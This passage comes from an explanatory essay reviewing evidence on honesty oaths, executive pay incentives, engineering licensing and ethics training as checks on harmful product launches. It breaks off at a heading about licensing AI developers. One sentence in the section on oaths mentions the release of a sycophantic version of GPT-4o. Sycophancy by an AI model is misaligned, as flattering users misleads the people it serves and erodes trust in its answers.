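| Adds that misreporting takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| Adds that tax avoidance cuts funding for schools, hospitals and welfare | 84.9% | 26.6% |
| Adds "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Adds that the promise is meant to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

On average, an oath raised the share of income reported by 3.9 percentage points, or 0.09 standard deviations. Ten of the 21 oaths did detectably better than no oath, including the three in the table with averages above 88%, but the plain promise did not. The best oath named the exact act in question and reduced the share of tax lost through under-reporting from 21.9% to 11.6%.

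Oaths that made clear what counted as dishonest tended to work well, while appeals to character, trust or empathy worked poorly. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that these appeals had little effect because participants were anonymous and had nobody to impress. The appeals might work better at a company where colleagues hear the promise.

The evidence that wording matters is weaker than the ranking suggests. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no oath did detectably better than the plain one. The researchers' forecasts of which oaths would do best were almost unrelated to the results. The researchers also did not test the same sentences without a promise, so a notice forbidding misreporting might have worked just as well. The benefit would then come from stating a clear rule rather than from taking an oath.

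The timing of the oath also mattered. People who took it just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of that income, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task and 82.3% for those who took no oath. Taking the oath before the task, which lasted at most two minutes, instead of after it cut the oath's average benefit roughly in half. Zickfeld and colleagues called the difference between the two timings too small to be substantial, because they had set their threshold at about five points.

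Other studies also suggest a small and uneven effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that oaths reduced dishonesty by 0.13 standard deviations overall across a series of experiments, though in one of them the oath made people more dishonest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a truth-telling oath lowered the share of dishonest messages in a game from 56% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The oath more than halved selfish lies, which cost the receiver money, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both sides. This could matter inside a company, where an optimistic safety report may please both the engineer who writes it and the manager who receives it.

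### Bankers and their oath

Reminding people of their profession could also make them less honest, if the profession has bad norms. *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested this with about 200 bank employees. Each tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results, knowing which reports would earn money. Researchers can estimate lying across a group from the total number of reported wins, though they can't tell whether a particular person lied. If 100 people toss ten times each, about 500 tosses should win, so a reported total of 600 would mean that they invented roughly 100 wins.

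Bank employees in the comparison group were honest on average. Those first prompted to think about their jobs reported too many wins, and Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26% of them cheated. A similar prompt did not make employees in other industries or students more dishonest.

Michel Maréchal told Scientific American that the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or whether dishonest people choose banking. Because employees were prompted at random, selection alone can't explain why only the prompted group cheated. This is some of the best experimental evidence that an occupation's culture can change behaviour, though it is less clear which part of the culture was responsible. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued that the prompted employees may have been acting as their profession requires, and that the experiment can't distinguish this from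 a corrupt business culture.

The result may also be specific to some banks. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the coin game with 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 employees of a bank in Asia. Prompting them to think about their work did not significantly increase dishonesty. However, the researchers had approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least willing to join. Their objection is fair, but the bank in their own study had also agreed to take part. Neither study can show how common the problem is, and Rahwan and colleagues advise caution in applying the 2014 result to other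 groups.

A 2014 press release about the original experiment, distributed by the news service idw, raised the idea of a professional oath for bankers, similar to the Hippocratic oath for doctors. Such an oath, together with ethics training and suitable pay, might lead bankers to think more about the long-term social effects of their work. The Netherlands has required all bank employees to swear an oath since 2015. Loonen and Rutgers (2016) report in *Swearing to be a Good Banker* that this requirement was not based on any empirical study. They surveyed 800 bankers, and DutchNews.nl reported that employees tended to oppose the oath and knew little about it.

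Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, had professional auditors ask 201 Dutch financial advisers at work for advice on a case that involved a conflict of interest. Advisers were less likely to put the bank's interests ahead of the client's if the auditor first mentioned the banker's oath. The effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted.

This is much closer to an ordinary working decision than a coin toss is, but the experiment doesn't show that swearing the oath made anyone more honest. The law had already required every adviser to swear it, so the experiment compared advisers who were reminded of their oath with advisers who weren't. The reminder also came from the person asking for advice, and advisers may have assumed that a client who knew about the oath would notice bad advice and complain.

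### From a sorting task to a product launch

The interventions that worked best concerned a particular duty and came just before people had to act on it. The most successful oath referred to the income participants were about to report, and the Dutch auditors mentioned the banker's oath just before asking for advice. By contrast, the ACM code covers all of computing, and the Ten Commandments contain no specific rule about number puzzles.

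However, the studies differ in many other ways, and their size alone might explain why some found an effect and others did not. Zickfeld and colleagues planned for about 1,000 people per oath, while McNamara and colleagues had about 50 professionals in each group. With groups that small, an effect as large as the best oath's would have been detected less than one time in five in any given scenario. The two results are therefore compatible, and nobody has shown that a code works less well than an oath.

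Sebastian Hafenbrädl, who co-wrote the oath study, told IESE Business School that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify. He advised companies to spell out the behaviour they want and avoid general pledges. Safety testing seems a natural place to try this. Before a release meeting, the engineer responsible for the tests could sign a statement that her report includes every test the product failed. A promise made on her first day at the company would have much less effect if the benefit of an oath fades as quickly as it seemed to in the tax game.

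But a company can release a harmful product without anyone lying. An honesty oath would have changed nothing when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, since its testers had already reported their doubts. The people in charge had to decide how much weight to give an uncertain harm to others. Players in the coin and tax games don't face that decision, because the right answer is always clear. The oaths that mentioned harm come closest to testing how people weigh it. The oath about money for the Red Cross did better than the one about schools, hospitals and welfare, which might mean that people care less about harm spread across a whole society, but the difference is too small to be sure.

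Participants in the tax game also had little to gain by cheating, since the average participant earned 49 pence and could gain about 17 pence by reporting nothing. Those who earned more were hardly any more likely to cheat, but nobody earned more than £1.02, so the game could not show whether people would break an oath for a launch bonus, as the economic models predict. Experiments inside AI companies are scarce, and most of the evidence on decisions with that much money at stake comes from company records.

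## Company records: does longer-term or safety-linked pay change decisions?

Companies don't assign executives' contracts at random, so researchers who work with company records have had to look for close votes and accidents of timing that approximate random assignment. Researchers can also ask executives directly whether they sacrifice long-term benefits for short-term ones, and a surprising number say yes.

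### What finance chiefs said they would cut

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. Asked what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, about 80% said it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project, even if that meant a small loss of value, and only 8% said it would change its accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounts but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions.

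Technology executives were more willing than others to make these trade-offs. Among them, 90% would cut discretionary spending, compared with 79% of other executives, and 72% would delay a project, compared with 53%.

Another question described a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose cost of capital was 12%, so the project was worth doing. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share. When the project would lower earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. When it would lower them from $1.90 to $1.80, missing the forecast, the average fell to 59%. At technology companies, it fell from 74% to 51%.

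In this survey, 78% of executives were willing to give up value for smoother earnings. Later papers often miscite the figure as the share who would sacrifice long-term value to meet an earnings target.

The executives' reasons fit Stein's model of managers trapped by what investors expect. Investors assume that a well-run company can always find another cent or two of earnings per share, so a small miss makes them suspect larger problems. One finance chief compared this to seeing a cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. Most executives said that hitting targets built credibility with investors (86%), supported the share price (82%) and protected the management team's reputation (77%). "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Only 40% agreed that their company tried to hit targets so that employees would earn their bonuses, and 30% disagreed.

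Graham and colleagues point out that executives may find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about their own bonuses. But if the executives' answers are accurate, much of the pressure would remain under a new bonus formula.

Only about one in ten of the executives approached replied, and the survey measured what they said they would do. Many also thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors punish a missed target so severely. None of the questions was about safety, though maintenance comes close, since a company can usually put it off for a quarter without anything going wrong.

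### Votes that narrowly pass or fail

If short-term pressure distorts decisions, giving executives a stake in distant results should change what they do. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, tested this with 808 proposals that shareholders of large US companies voted on between 1997 and 2012. The proposals asked companies to pay executives more in shares or options they would have to hold for some time, or in awards tied to long-term goals. In February 2005, for example, shareholders of the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies passed such a proposal with 50.1% of the vote.

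Companies that passed such proposals were typically about 40% smaller by market value than companies that rejected them, and had more of their shares owned by large institutions. These differences were much smaller among the 65 proposals that finished within five percentage points of the required majority.

Sixty-five votes is a small sample, so Flammer and Bansal also used the other votes. They fitted one smooth curve to the results of companies where the proposal failed and another to the results of companies where it passed. Each curve showed how results varied with the share of votes in favour. If passing a proposal made no difference, the two curves should meet at the threshold. A gap there is the estimated effect of passing the proposal.

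On the day of the meeting, the gap in share-price returns was 1.14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 1.9%. That is about $160 million for the median company, which was worth about $14 billion. Lopsided votes had no clear effect on prices, presumably because investors already knew how they would end.

The companies' accounts changed more slowly. The table gives the estimated effect of passing a proposal, compared with the two years before the vote.

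| Measure | Year of the vote | One year later | Two to four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit as a share of assets | −0.3 points | +0.4 points | +0.9 points |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | −0.2 points | +0.8 points | +1.9 points |
| Sales growth | −1.5 points | +1.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Research spending as a share of assets | +0.4 points | +0.5 points | +0.4 points |

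Research spending rose before profits did, as one would expect if executives had begun to take a longer view. It rose by 0.4 percentage points, about a tenth of the sample average of 3.9% of assets. The early dips in profit and sales growth could easily be due to chance. The later rises in profit only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and the rise in sales growth narrowly misses it.

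A successful vote did not oblige the board to act. Flammer and Bansal could not see which boards adopted the proposals, but they found that chief executives' long-term pay rose substantially after a proposal narrowly passed. By contrast, *The Efficacy of Shareholder Voting* examined votes on share-based pay plans and found little evidence that low support or rejection changed chief executives' later pay.

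### Were the close votes really decided by chance?

Bach and Metzger (2016), in *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?*, doubted that close shareholder votes are free of managers' influence. They examined shareholder proposals on corporate governance from 2003 to 2016 and found that about 75% more failed by a percentage point than passed by one. Managers could cause this pattern because the firm that collects the votes can give them a running count before the meeting, which they can use to win over undecided shareholders or get supportive ones to vote. Bach and Metzger estimated that 11% of the proposals that lost by less than ten points would have passed without managers' influence.

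Flammer and Bansal had checked for the same pattern in the votes they studied and found no sign of it. Both results may be right, because Bach and Metzger found the pattern only for some kinds of proposal, and only from 2003 onwards, when companies had begun to carry out most proposals that passed. Managers seemed to tip votes on reforms that a leading adviser to shareholders usually supported, but not when the sponsor was a large institution. Proposals on long-term pay may have worried managers less.

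But the check is weak because only 19 of the 808 votes fell within 2.5 points of the threshold. If managers had tipped these as often as they tipped governance votes in general, one might expect about 12 failures and 7 passes. If passing and failing were equally likely, at least 12 of the 19 would fail about 18% of the time, so that split would not stand out. The comparison of company sizes is similarly imprecise. Among the 65 closest votes, the companies that passed a proposal could have been, on average, a third the size of the others or more than twice their size without the difference being statistically significant.

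Manipulation of close votes would probably make long-term pay look better than it is. The managers who are best at defeating shareholder proposals may also run their companies less well. If so, the companies where proposals narrowly failed would have fallen behind regardless of how their executives were paid. The published version of *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) concludes that researchers can't routinely treat close votes as a natural experiment.

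### When executives' shares come due

Other studies look at executives whose horizons became shorter. Companies usually pay chief executives partly in shares and options that vest over several years, which means the executive can't sell or use them until they vest. In Stein's model, a manager's temptation to boost current profits depends on how many shares she is about to sell. Her actual sales are a poor measure of that temptation, because she might sell shares and cut investment for the same reason, such as private knowledge that the company's prospects are poor.

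In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen examined whether investment changed with the amount of the chief executive's stock and options due to vest each quarter. The company had typically set the vesting dates years earlier, when it could hardly have known what investment opportunities that quarter would bring. When the amount was larger by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more in shares, 16% above the average. Growth in spending on research, buildings and equipment fell by 0.2% of the company's assets at an annual rate, equal to 11% of the average investment rate.

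Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, distinguishes showing that pay caused an action from showing that the action reduced the company's long-run value. The vesting dates help with the first. For the second, Edmans and colleagues had to consider other explanations, because investing less is not always worse, and they could see how much a company invested but not whether it invested well.

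If executives tend to overspend and the prospect of selling shares disciplines them, one might expect them to save money elsewhere too, but operating costs stayed the same relative to sales. Boards would have needed remarkable foresight to schedule shares to vest when good investments would run out, and the result held when the researchers used only grants at least two years old. The cuts were generally smaller at companies with more large shareholders, who have good reason to look beyond current earnings.

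The chief executives' next actions also suggest self-interest. In quarters when more of their shares vested, companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, and the executives' share sales clustered just after those announcements. These findings make short-sightedness the most likely general explanation for the cuts, though they don't prove that any particular cut was a mistake.

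An accounting rule provides a separate test. From 2005 or 2006, companies had to record the cost of executives' stock options, including unvested options granted years earlier. A company could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest immediately. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found 723 companies that did so. This cut their chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options by 78%.

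The companies chose to speed up vesting, so they might have differed in other ways from companies that didn't. But their timing depended largely on when their financial year ended, because the rule took effect in each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to comply first, so they were much more likely to speed up vesting in 2005. Those whose year ended between January and May tended to do it in 2006. Ladika and Sautner could therefore check whether each group cut investment in the year it tended to speed up vesting.

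The median company cut spending by $14 million, and the cuts were larger where executives' horizons had shortened more. The companies soon reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the following year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

Together, the shareholder votes and the two vesting studies make a fairly strong case that the timing of pay affects how executives spend company money. The vesting results are more secure because the two studies agree with each other and don't depend on close votes.

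Even so, longer vesting periods may not make executives more patient. In *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, Laux (2011) used a theoretical model to show that they can encourage short-sighted decisions if the board might replace the chief executive before her options vest. In an invented example, she would forfeit $10 million in options if she lost her job, and delaying a product for further tests would raise her chance of dismissal from 5% to 15%. The delay would cost her $1 million in expected pay. If her options had already vested, she would lose none of that money.

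### A longer horizon can still leave outsiders exposed

These studies mostly track what happens inside the company, such as research, equipment, profits and share prices. They support the claim that long-term pay leads firms to plan further ahead. Only one of their measures comes close to testing whether such pay also reduces harm to other people.

Flammer and Bansal used an index that counts a company's strengths in how it treats employees, customers, the environment and society. Two to four years after a proposal narrowly passed, companies had gained 0.63 strengths, compared with an average total of about 4.5. Most of the gain, 0.39, came from the treatment of employees. The environment accounted for 0.17, or roughly one extra strength for every six companies. The gains for customers (0.02) and society (0.05) were too small to distinguish from zero, although a technology product's users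 and the people around them are most exposed to its long-term harm.

The index also counts only strengths, so if a company started a programme to prevent pollution and then caused a large chemical spill, its score would still go up.

US plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency each year. Companies release about 15% more in years when they exactly meet analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. Their production isn't unusually high in those years, so they are probably saving money on pollution control. Companies with good environmental ratings pollute less on average, but their releases rise by more than other companies' when they only just meet a forecast. A good record may let them relax their standards for a year without much trouble from regulators or the public.

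The same companies do not release more sulphur dioxide in those years. Public monitoring stations measure that gas continuously, whereas companies report the other chemicals themselves, months later. So financial pressure seems to increase pollution mainly where outsiders are slow to see it. This indirectly supports long-term pay, because executives who worried less about the next quarter would have less reason to save money this way. But these comparisons concern earnings targets, and nobody varied the executives' contracts.

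One of the two claims can be true without the other because the company may never bear most of the harm. In the earlier example of a delayed release, the company's share of $100 million of harm was worth only $2.3 million today if it fell due in ten years. An executive who looks only one year ahead would ignore that share, while a perfectly patient one who cares only about the company's value would count it as $2.3 million. Long-term pay would therefore persuade an executive with only the company's value in mind to spend $1 million on preventing the harm, but not $10 million.

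Patience could even increase harm. After the close votes, companies applied for more patents in fields that were new to them, and more of their patents were either great successes or failures. This is good for innovation, but unfamiliar technology may also bring risks that nobody has studied. Some harmful strategies also require patience, such as losing money for years to make users dependent on a product.

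### Paying executives for environmental and social results

A board can pay executives directly for preventing harm instead of waiting for the harm to affect the share price. Many companies now tie part of their executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures. Such pay can offset a reward for speed, but executives may work only on what the contract measures (the multitask problem).

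*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2022) studied companies across countries and found that those tying executive pay to ESG performance improved on key ESG outcomes but not financially. Use of ESG measures in pay varied by country, industry and firm in ways consistent with boards choosing them for sensible reasons. It was also associated with pressure from institutional investors through voting, trading and talks with management.

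Safety-linked pay may be just for show, because a board can choose a target that the company was going to meet anyway, or one so vague that the board can declare success every year. Suppose $100,000 of an executive's possible $1 million bonus depends on "progress in product safety". If the board always awards between 90% and 100% of that part, only $10,000 really depends on safety, although the annual report would still show $100,000.

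*Executive Compensation and ESG Performance*, a summary of the same research, rejects the idea that ESG pay is mainly for show, because outcomes improved afterward. This is a fair reply to the strongest version of the objection, that every target is empty, since there would then be no particular reason for results to improve. The lack of a financial gain doesn't count against the practice either, because preventing harm to outsiders often costs a company money and earns it nothing.

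The reply is weaker evidence that the pay caused the improvement. Companies chose when to adopt these contracts, and no close vote or accounting deadline made the timing arbitrary. An investor who presses a board to link pay to emissions is probably also pressing it to cut emissions, so they might have fallen just as far without the bonus. Boards may also be most willing to accept targets they already expect to do well on. The evidence that ESG pay changes behaviour is therefore much weaker than the evidence that vesting dates do, even though the purpose of ESG pay is closer to preventing harm.

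Rare disasters are hard to deal with through pay of any kind. Suppose that a company holds back $5 million of an executive's pay for five years and cancels it if her product causes a serious accident. Extra testing would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The tests are then worth half a percent of $5 million to her, or $25,000, and a bonus of $200,000 for an early launch would easily outweigh that. To match the launch bonus, the company would have to hold back $40 million. (These figures are invented too, and they leave out her conscience and her reputation.)

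A board could instead tie pay to things that happen often enough to measure, such as finishing every required test before a release or fixing known faults within a month. Executives can control these, and auditors can check them. But executives then have a reason to keep the list of required tests short and the definition of a fault narrow, so someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch needs to write both.

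## Engineering as a profession: training, licensing and discipline

People who design buildings in the United States must follow rules that neither they nor their employers wrote. City building codes set the loads a structure must withstand, and state law determines who may design it and who is responsible for the design. An engineer who ignores these duties can lose the right to practise, whatever her employer thinks of her work, while most software developers face no comparable rules or penalties.

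### What a licence adds to a code of ethics

A professional norm is strongest when it puts the public above the employer and when the profession controls who may practise and can expel people who break the norm. Engineering codes of ethics already put the public first. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, says engineers have this duty because they understand technical matters better than other people and hold a licence from the state.

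State law controls entry to the profession and provides the power to expel engineers from it. The Missouri Court of Appeals described that state's system in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). With a few exemptions, practising engineering without a certificate was a misdemeanour. Engineers had to put a personal seal on their plans. An engineer who sealed even one document became responsible for the whole project, unless she disclaimed parts of it in writing. The state could revoke her certificate for gross negligence, misconduct or dishonesty.

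Licensing strengthens Luegenbiehl and Davis's argument about engineers who refuse to do unsafe work. An employer can dismiss an engineer who refuses, but it still needs a licensed engineer to seal the plans. The replacement could also lose their licence, so the norm of refusing unsafe work does not depend entirely on their conscience.

A software developer in the United States can usually write and release a product without passing an exam or putting a professional seal on it. She may join the Association for Computing Machinery and accept its code of ethics, but she doesn't need to be a member to work, and she could keep working if it expelled her. When a manager pressures her, she can usually only object, whereas a structural engineer can reply that the law forbids her to seal plans she hasn't supervised.

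### The Hyatt Regency collapse

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same steel rods, one above the other. The steel fabricator had trouble making this arrangement and proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. It was as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and held on to the other's legs, so that the upper one had to support both.

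Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, told a technician that the new arrangement was "basically the same" as the old one, but had not done the necessary calculations. Jack Gillum, his supervisor, had sealed the structural drawings without making sure anyone had reviewed the relevant one. Even the original connections did not meet the city's building code.

The engineers had another chance to find the fault. After the roof of the hotel's atrium collapsed during construction, the owner paid their firm extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, yet reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

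Missouri's licensing board revoked the certificates of both men and their firm, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision. The engineers argued that, by custom, the fabricator designs such connections. The court held that custom could not override the statute, which exempted the fabricator's employees from licensing and put the responsibility on the project's engineer. The engineers also argued that one of their mistakes, failing to specify stronger steel for the rods, had not caused the collapse. The court replied that they had breached their duty once their design went into the building, and could be disciplined "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred".

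In principle, this rule solves a problem with penalties for rare disasters, which is that an engineer who cuts corners will probably never face them. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing her licence would cost an engineer $1 million and that skipping a calculation creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collapse. If the board acts only after a collapse, skipping the calculation costs her $1,000 on average. If the board punishes the omission itself and catches one in 20 such omissions, the average cost is $50,000. But a board first has to learn of the omission, and Missouri's board filed its complaint more than two and a half years after the walkways fell.

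An engineer disciplined in one state could also face discipline in another. The Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) accepted the surrender of Gillum's registration there and barred him from reapplying without its approval.

The case shows that the profession could expel people, but Duncan and Gillum didn't check the design even though they could lose their licences. Nobody had overruled them, whereas managers overruled the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It is unclear how much more careful the threat of discipline makes other engineers. Mark Golden, then NSPE's executive director, strongly supported licensing but accepted in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden, 2017) that nobody can know how many failures it has prevented.

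### The flaw in the Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer of Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that stands on a central core and four columns, one at the middle of each side. In June 1978, a year after construction ended, a student's question led him to revisit his calculations. He found that diagonal winds increased the tension in some of the girders by 40%. The extra tension was dangerous because his firm had let the fabricator bolt the joints instead of welding them. He estimated that the tower could not withstand a storm stronger than the kind that occurs about once every 16 years, and the hurricane season was approaching.

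LeMessurier told Citicorp, the bank that owned the building, and proposed a repair. Crews welded steel plates over the joints before the autumn storms. In a 2007 column for the American Society of Civil Engineers, Hoke called LeMessurier's behaviour exemplary and noted that the mistake had not damaged his reputation.

Her column doesn't mention that LeMessurier and the others involved hid the danger from the public. Kremer describes how they did it in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*. A Citicorp executive told the Wall Street Journal that engineers had assured the bank the building was in no danger. LeMessurier told the trade magazine Engineering News-Record that the tower had more than enough support. Officials secretly planned to evacuate 156 city blocks, and the Red Cross estimated that a collapse could kill up to 200,000 people. The public learned of the danger from a New Yorker article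 in 1995. That year, LeMessurier told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that his "white lies" had been entirely moral because the truth would have terrified people needlessly.

The ethics board of the engineers' society disagreed when it considered an almost identical case without naming the building. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*, the board commended the structural engineer for promptly reporting the flaw and designing a repair, but ruled that both he and the city's engineer had acted unethically by keeping the flaw secret. The board accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern, but thousands of people had remained in danger for months with only an untested evacuation plan to protect them.

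Secrecy also prevented other engineers from learning a useful lesson for nearly two decades. Kremer reports that in 1996 LeMessurier told another MIT audience about a fifty-storey building that was likely to collapse. He refused to identify it and added that "there are a lot of them out there".

*Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, published in ENR, the magazine that LeMessurier had misled, reviews a book by Michael Greenburg based partly on LeMessurier's private file. The review concludes that, in light of the book, LeMessurier deserves less credit for his confession, but still some. DeCarolis, an architect who has written about his own connection to the case, notes that newer research suggests the repairs may have been unnecessary. That wouldn't change the ethical judgment much, since LeMessurier believed at the time that the tower could fall.

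He risked his reputation by reporting the flaw to the owner. But he ran his own firm, so no employer could overrule him, and if the tower had fallen, investigators would probably have traced the fault to him. The case is also famous because he spoke up, and ethics textbooks don't include engineers who find a flaw and successfully keep quiet about it.

### Most industrial engineers need no licence

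Duncan and Gillum needed licences because they designed a building for a client. Missouri exempted manufacturers' full-time employees if their engineering related to their employer's own products, so an engineer designing brakes for a carmaker could work without a licence. According to NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions*, 53 US states and territories have licensing exemptions, to varying degrees.

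Golden reports a common explanation that legislators accepted the exemption for industry to reduce companies' resistance to the original licensing laws, which covered every state by 1950. He adds that employers do not encourage the vast majority of engineers in industry and manufacturing to get a licence. The exemption therefore removes the threat of expulsion in many companies where commercial pressure on engineers may be strong.

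In *Licensure Exemptions*, a position statement revised in 2023, NSPE argues that the exemptions should end for engineers in charge of work that could affect public safety. The society wants someone in the chain of decisions whose duty to safety overrides all others. Its members would benefit if the law made their licence compulsory, but the argument has some merit, because an exempt engineer who approves a dangerous product has no licence for the state to revoke.

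Other engineers defend the exemption. In a statement that the chemical engineers' institute endorsed, a public affairs unit of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers said it would reconsider its support if most licensing boards made it easier to use a licence in other states (ASME, 2014). It also wanted any state that ended the exemption to protect the jobs of engineers already in charge of such work. These worries about cost and disruption are reasonable, but they don't resolve the point about accountability.

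The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced a specialised licensing exam for software engineers in the United States in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings, and another 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES withdrew the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation that had helped to develop the exam, pointed out that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam that many competent developers had not been suitably trained for. Software engineers with that training can still take a computer engineering exam. Most developers also had little to gain from a licence, since they could do the same work without one. The low numbers are therefore a poor guide to whether developers would accept a professional standard that applied to everyone.

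### An ethics exam that changed conduct

The strongest evidence that ethics instruction can change behaviour comes from finance. People can qualify to give investment advice in the United States by passing an exam called the Series 66. Before 2010, 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics, including the duty to put investors' interests first, and 20% covered technical material. In 2010 the exam changed to an even split between the two.

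In *Can ethics be taught?* (2020), Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter used this change as a natural experiment, with data from 2007 to 2017 on nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers. The misconduct on these people's records ranged from failing to inform customers of risks to forging signatures and theft.

The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place in the same year but had passed different versions of the exam, so differences between employers or local economies could not explain the results. Advisers who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. For example, if 8 in 1,000 of the newer group did so, about 6 in 1,000 of the older group would.

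The older group also had more experience on average, but the tests controlled for this (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught*). The change in the exam could also have attracted different people to the job, but Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that neither this nor better knowledge of particular rules fully explained the result. The exam seemed to have changed what advisers regarded as acceptable.

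The ethics questions had the most effect on the least experienced advisers and little or no effect on people who had already committed misconduct in an earlier role. This makes sense if the exam shapes people's habits before they are set. A general difference between people who qualified before and after the financial crisis wouldn't easily explain this pattern, though such a difference could still exist. The records also leave out any misconduct that nobody noticed.

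Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave a firm after a scandal, such as the one at Wells Fargo, a bank that opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. When more of these advisers left a firm in one year, a scandal was more likely to break there the next. Sutherland attributes this to employees often seeing early warning signs. The firm may also behave worse once its more careful people have gone. If so, ethics training could keep individuals from taking part in wrongdoing but leave the firm with fewer people to resist it.

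Advisers had to study the material to qualify, which may be why the exam worked better than briefly showing developers the ACM code. A compulsory exam could influence young engineers in the same way, though those in exempt industries may never take it. The result applies best to breaches of clear rules, such as sealing plans without reviewing them or falsifying a test report. Advisers owe a duty to clients they can name, and forging a client's signature is plainly wrong. An engineer deciding whether a product needs six more months of testing often has no such rule to apply, and a manager may make the decision for her.

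### What ethics courses change

Ethics courses without a licensing exam have a weaker record. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* combined results from 25 programmes and found minimal effects on ethical perceptions, awareness or behaviour.

Ethics teaching does not consistently improve even engineering students' scores on ethics tests. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) reviews several earlier studies that used the Defining Issues Test, which scores how people reason about moral dilemmas. Drake and colleagues found in 2005 that neither a full-semester ethics course nor a shorter module significantly improved the scores. In 2019 Hess and colleagues taught graduate students a method of ethical reasoning, and the students' scores improved on a test written for engineers but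 not on the Defining Issues Test.

Better reasoning doesn't guarantee better conduct either. Harding and colleagues surveyed 450 engineering students twice, two years apart. The students' reasoning scores rose and they volunteered more, but they also became more likely to cheat. The study followed students through their degrees instead of testing a particular course, so it doesn't show that ethics teaching caused the cheating. Still, the results show why higher test scores are a poor substitute for evidence of how people behave.

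Training can also have unwanted effects. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that the intervention did not work as intended and seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise. The paper suggests reforming research environments instead of individuals.

The sociologist Erin Cech argued in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) that an engineering degree may teach students to care less about the public. She followed 326 students who entered engineering programmes at four universities in Massachusetts in 2003. According to Rice University's *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), the students answered surveys every spring and again 18 months after graduation. They rated the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities, and of goals such as improving society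 and helping others in need.

In a study of four universities, engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during their degrees and did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. The decline was similar at all four, even though two had unusually innovative teaching. Cech told the National Society of Professional Engineers that one cause was a belief that engineers can and should keep technical work separate from politics and culture. Students who learn that social questions are somebody else's job may later think the same about a product's effects on outsiders.

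Howland and colleagues followed 226 students at four other US universities from 2015 to 2019 and did not find this decline. The students' social concern stayed steady, their knowledge of ethics improved modestly, and they consistently rated health and safety as the most important consideration in engineering. However, these students were the 30% of the 757 initial respondents who completed all three surveys, and they may have been unusually conscientious.

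The two studies may disagree because they covered different universities or years, or asked different questions. Cech followed only engineering students, so a general loss of idealism between the ages of 18 and 22 could look like an effect of engineering education. Both studies also measured what students said, and a student who no longer rates "improving society" highly might still refuse to approve a dangerous bridge.

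### Could licensing work for AI developers?

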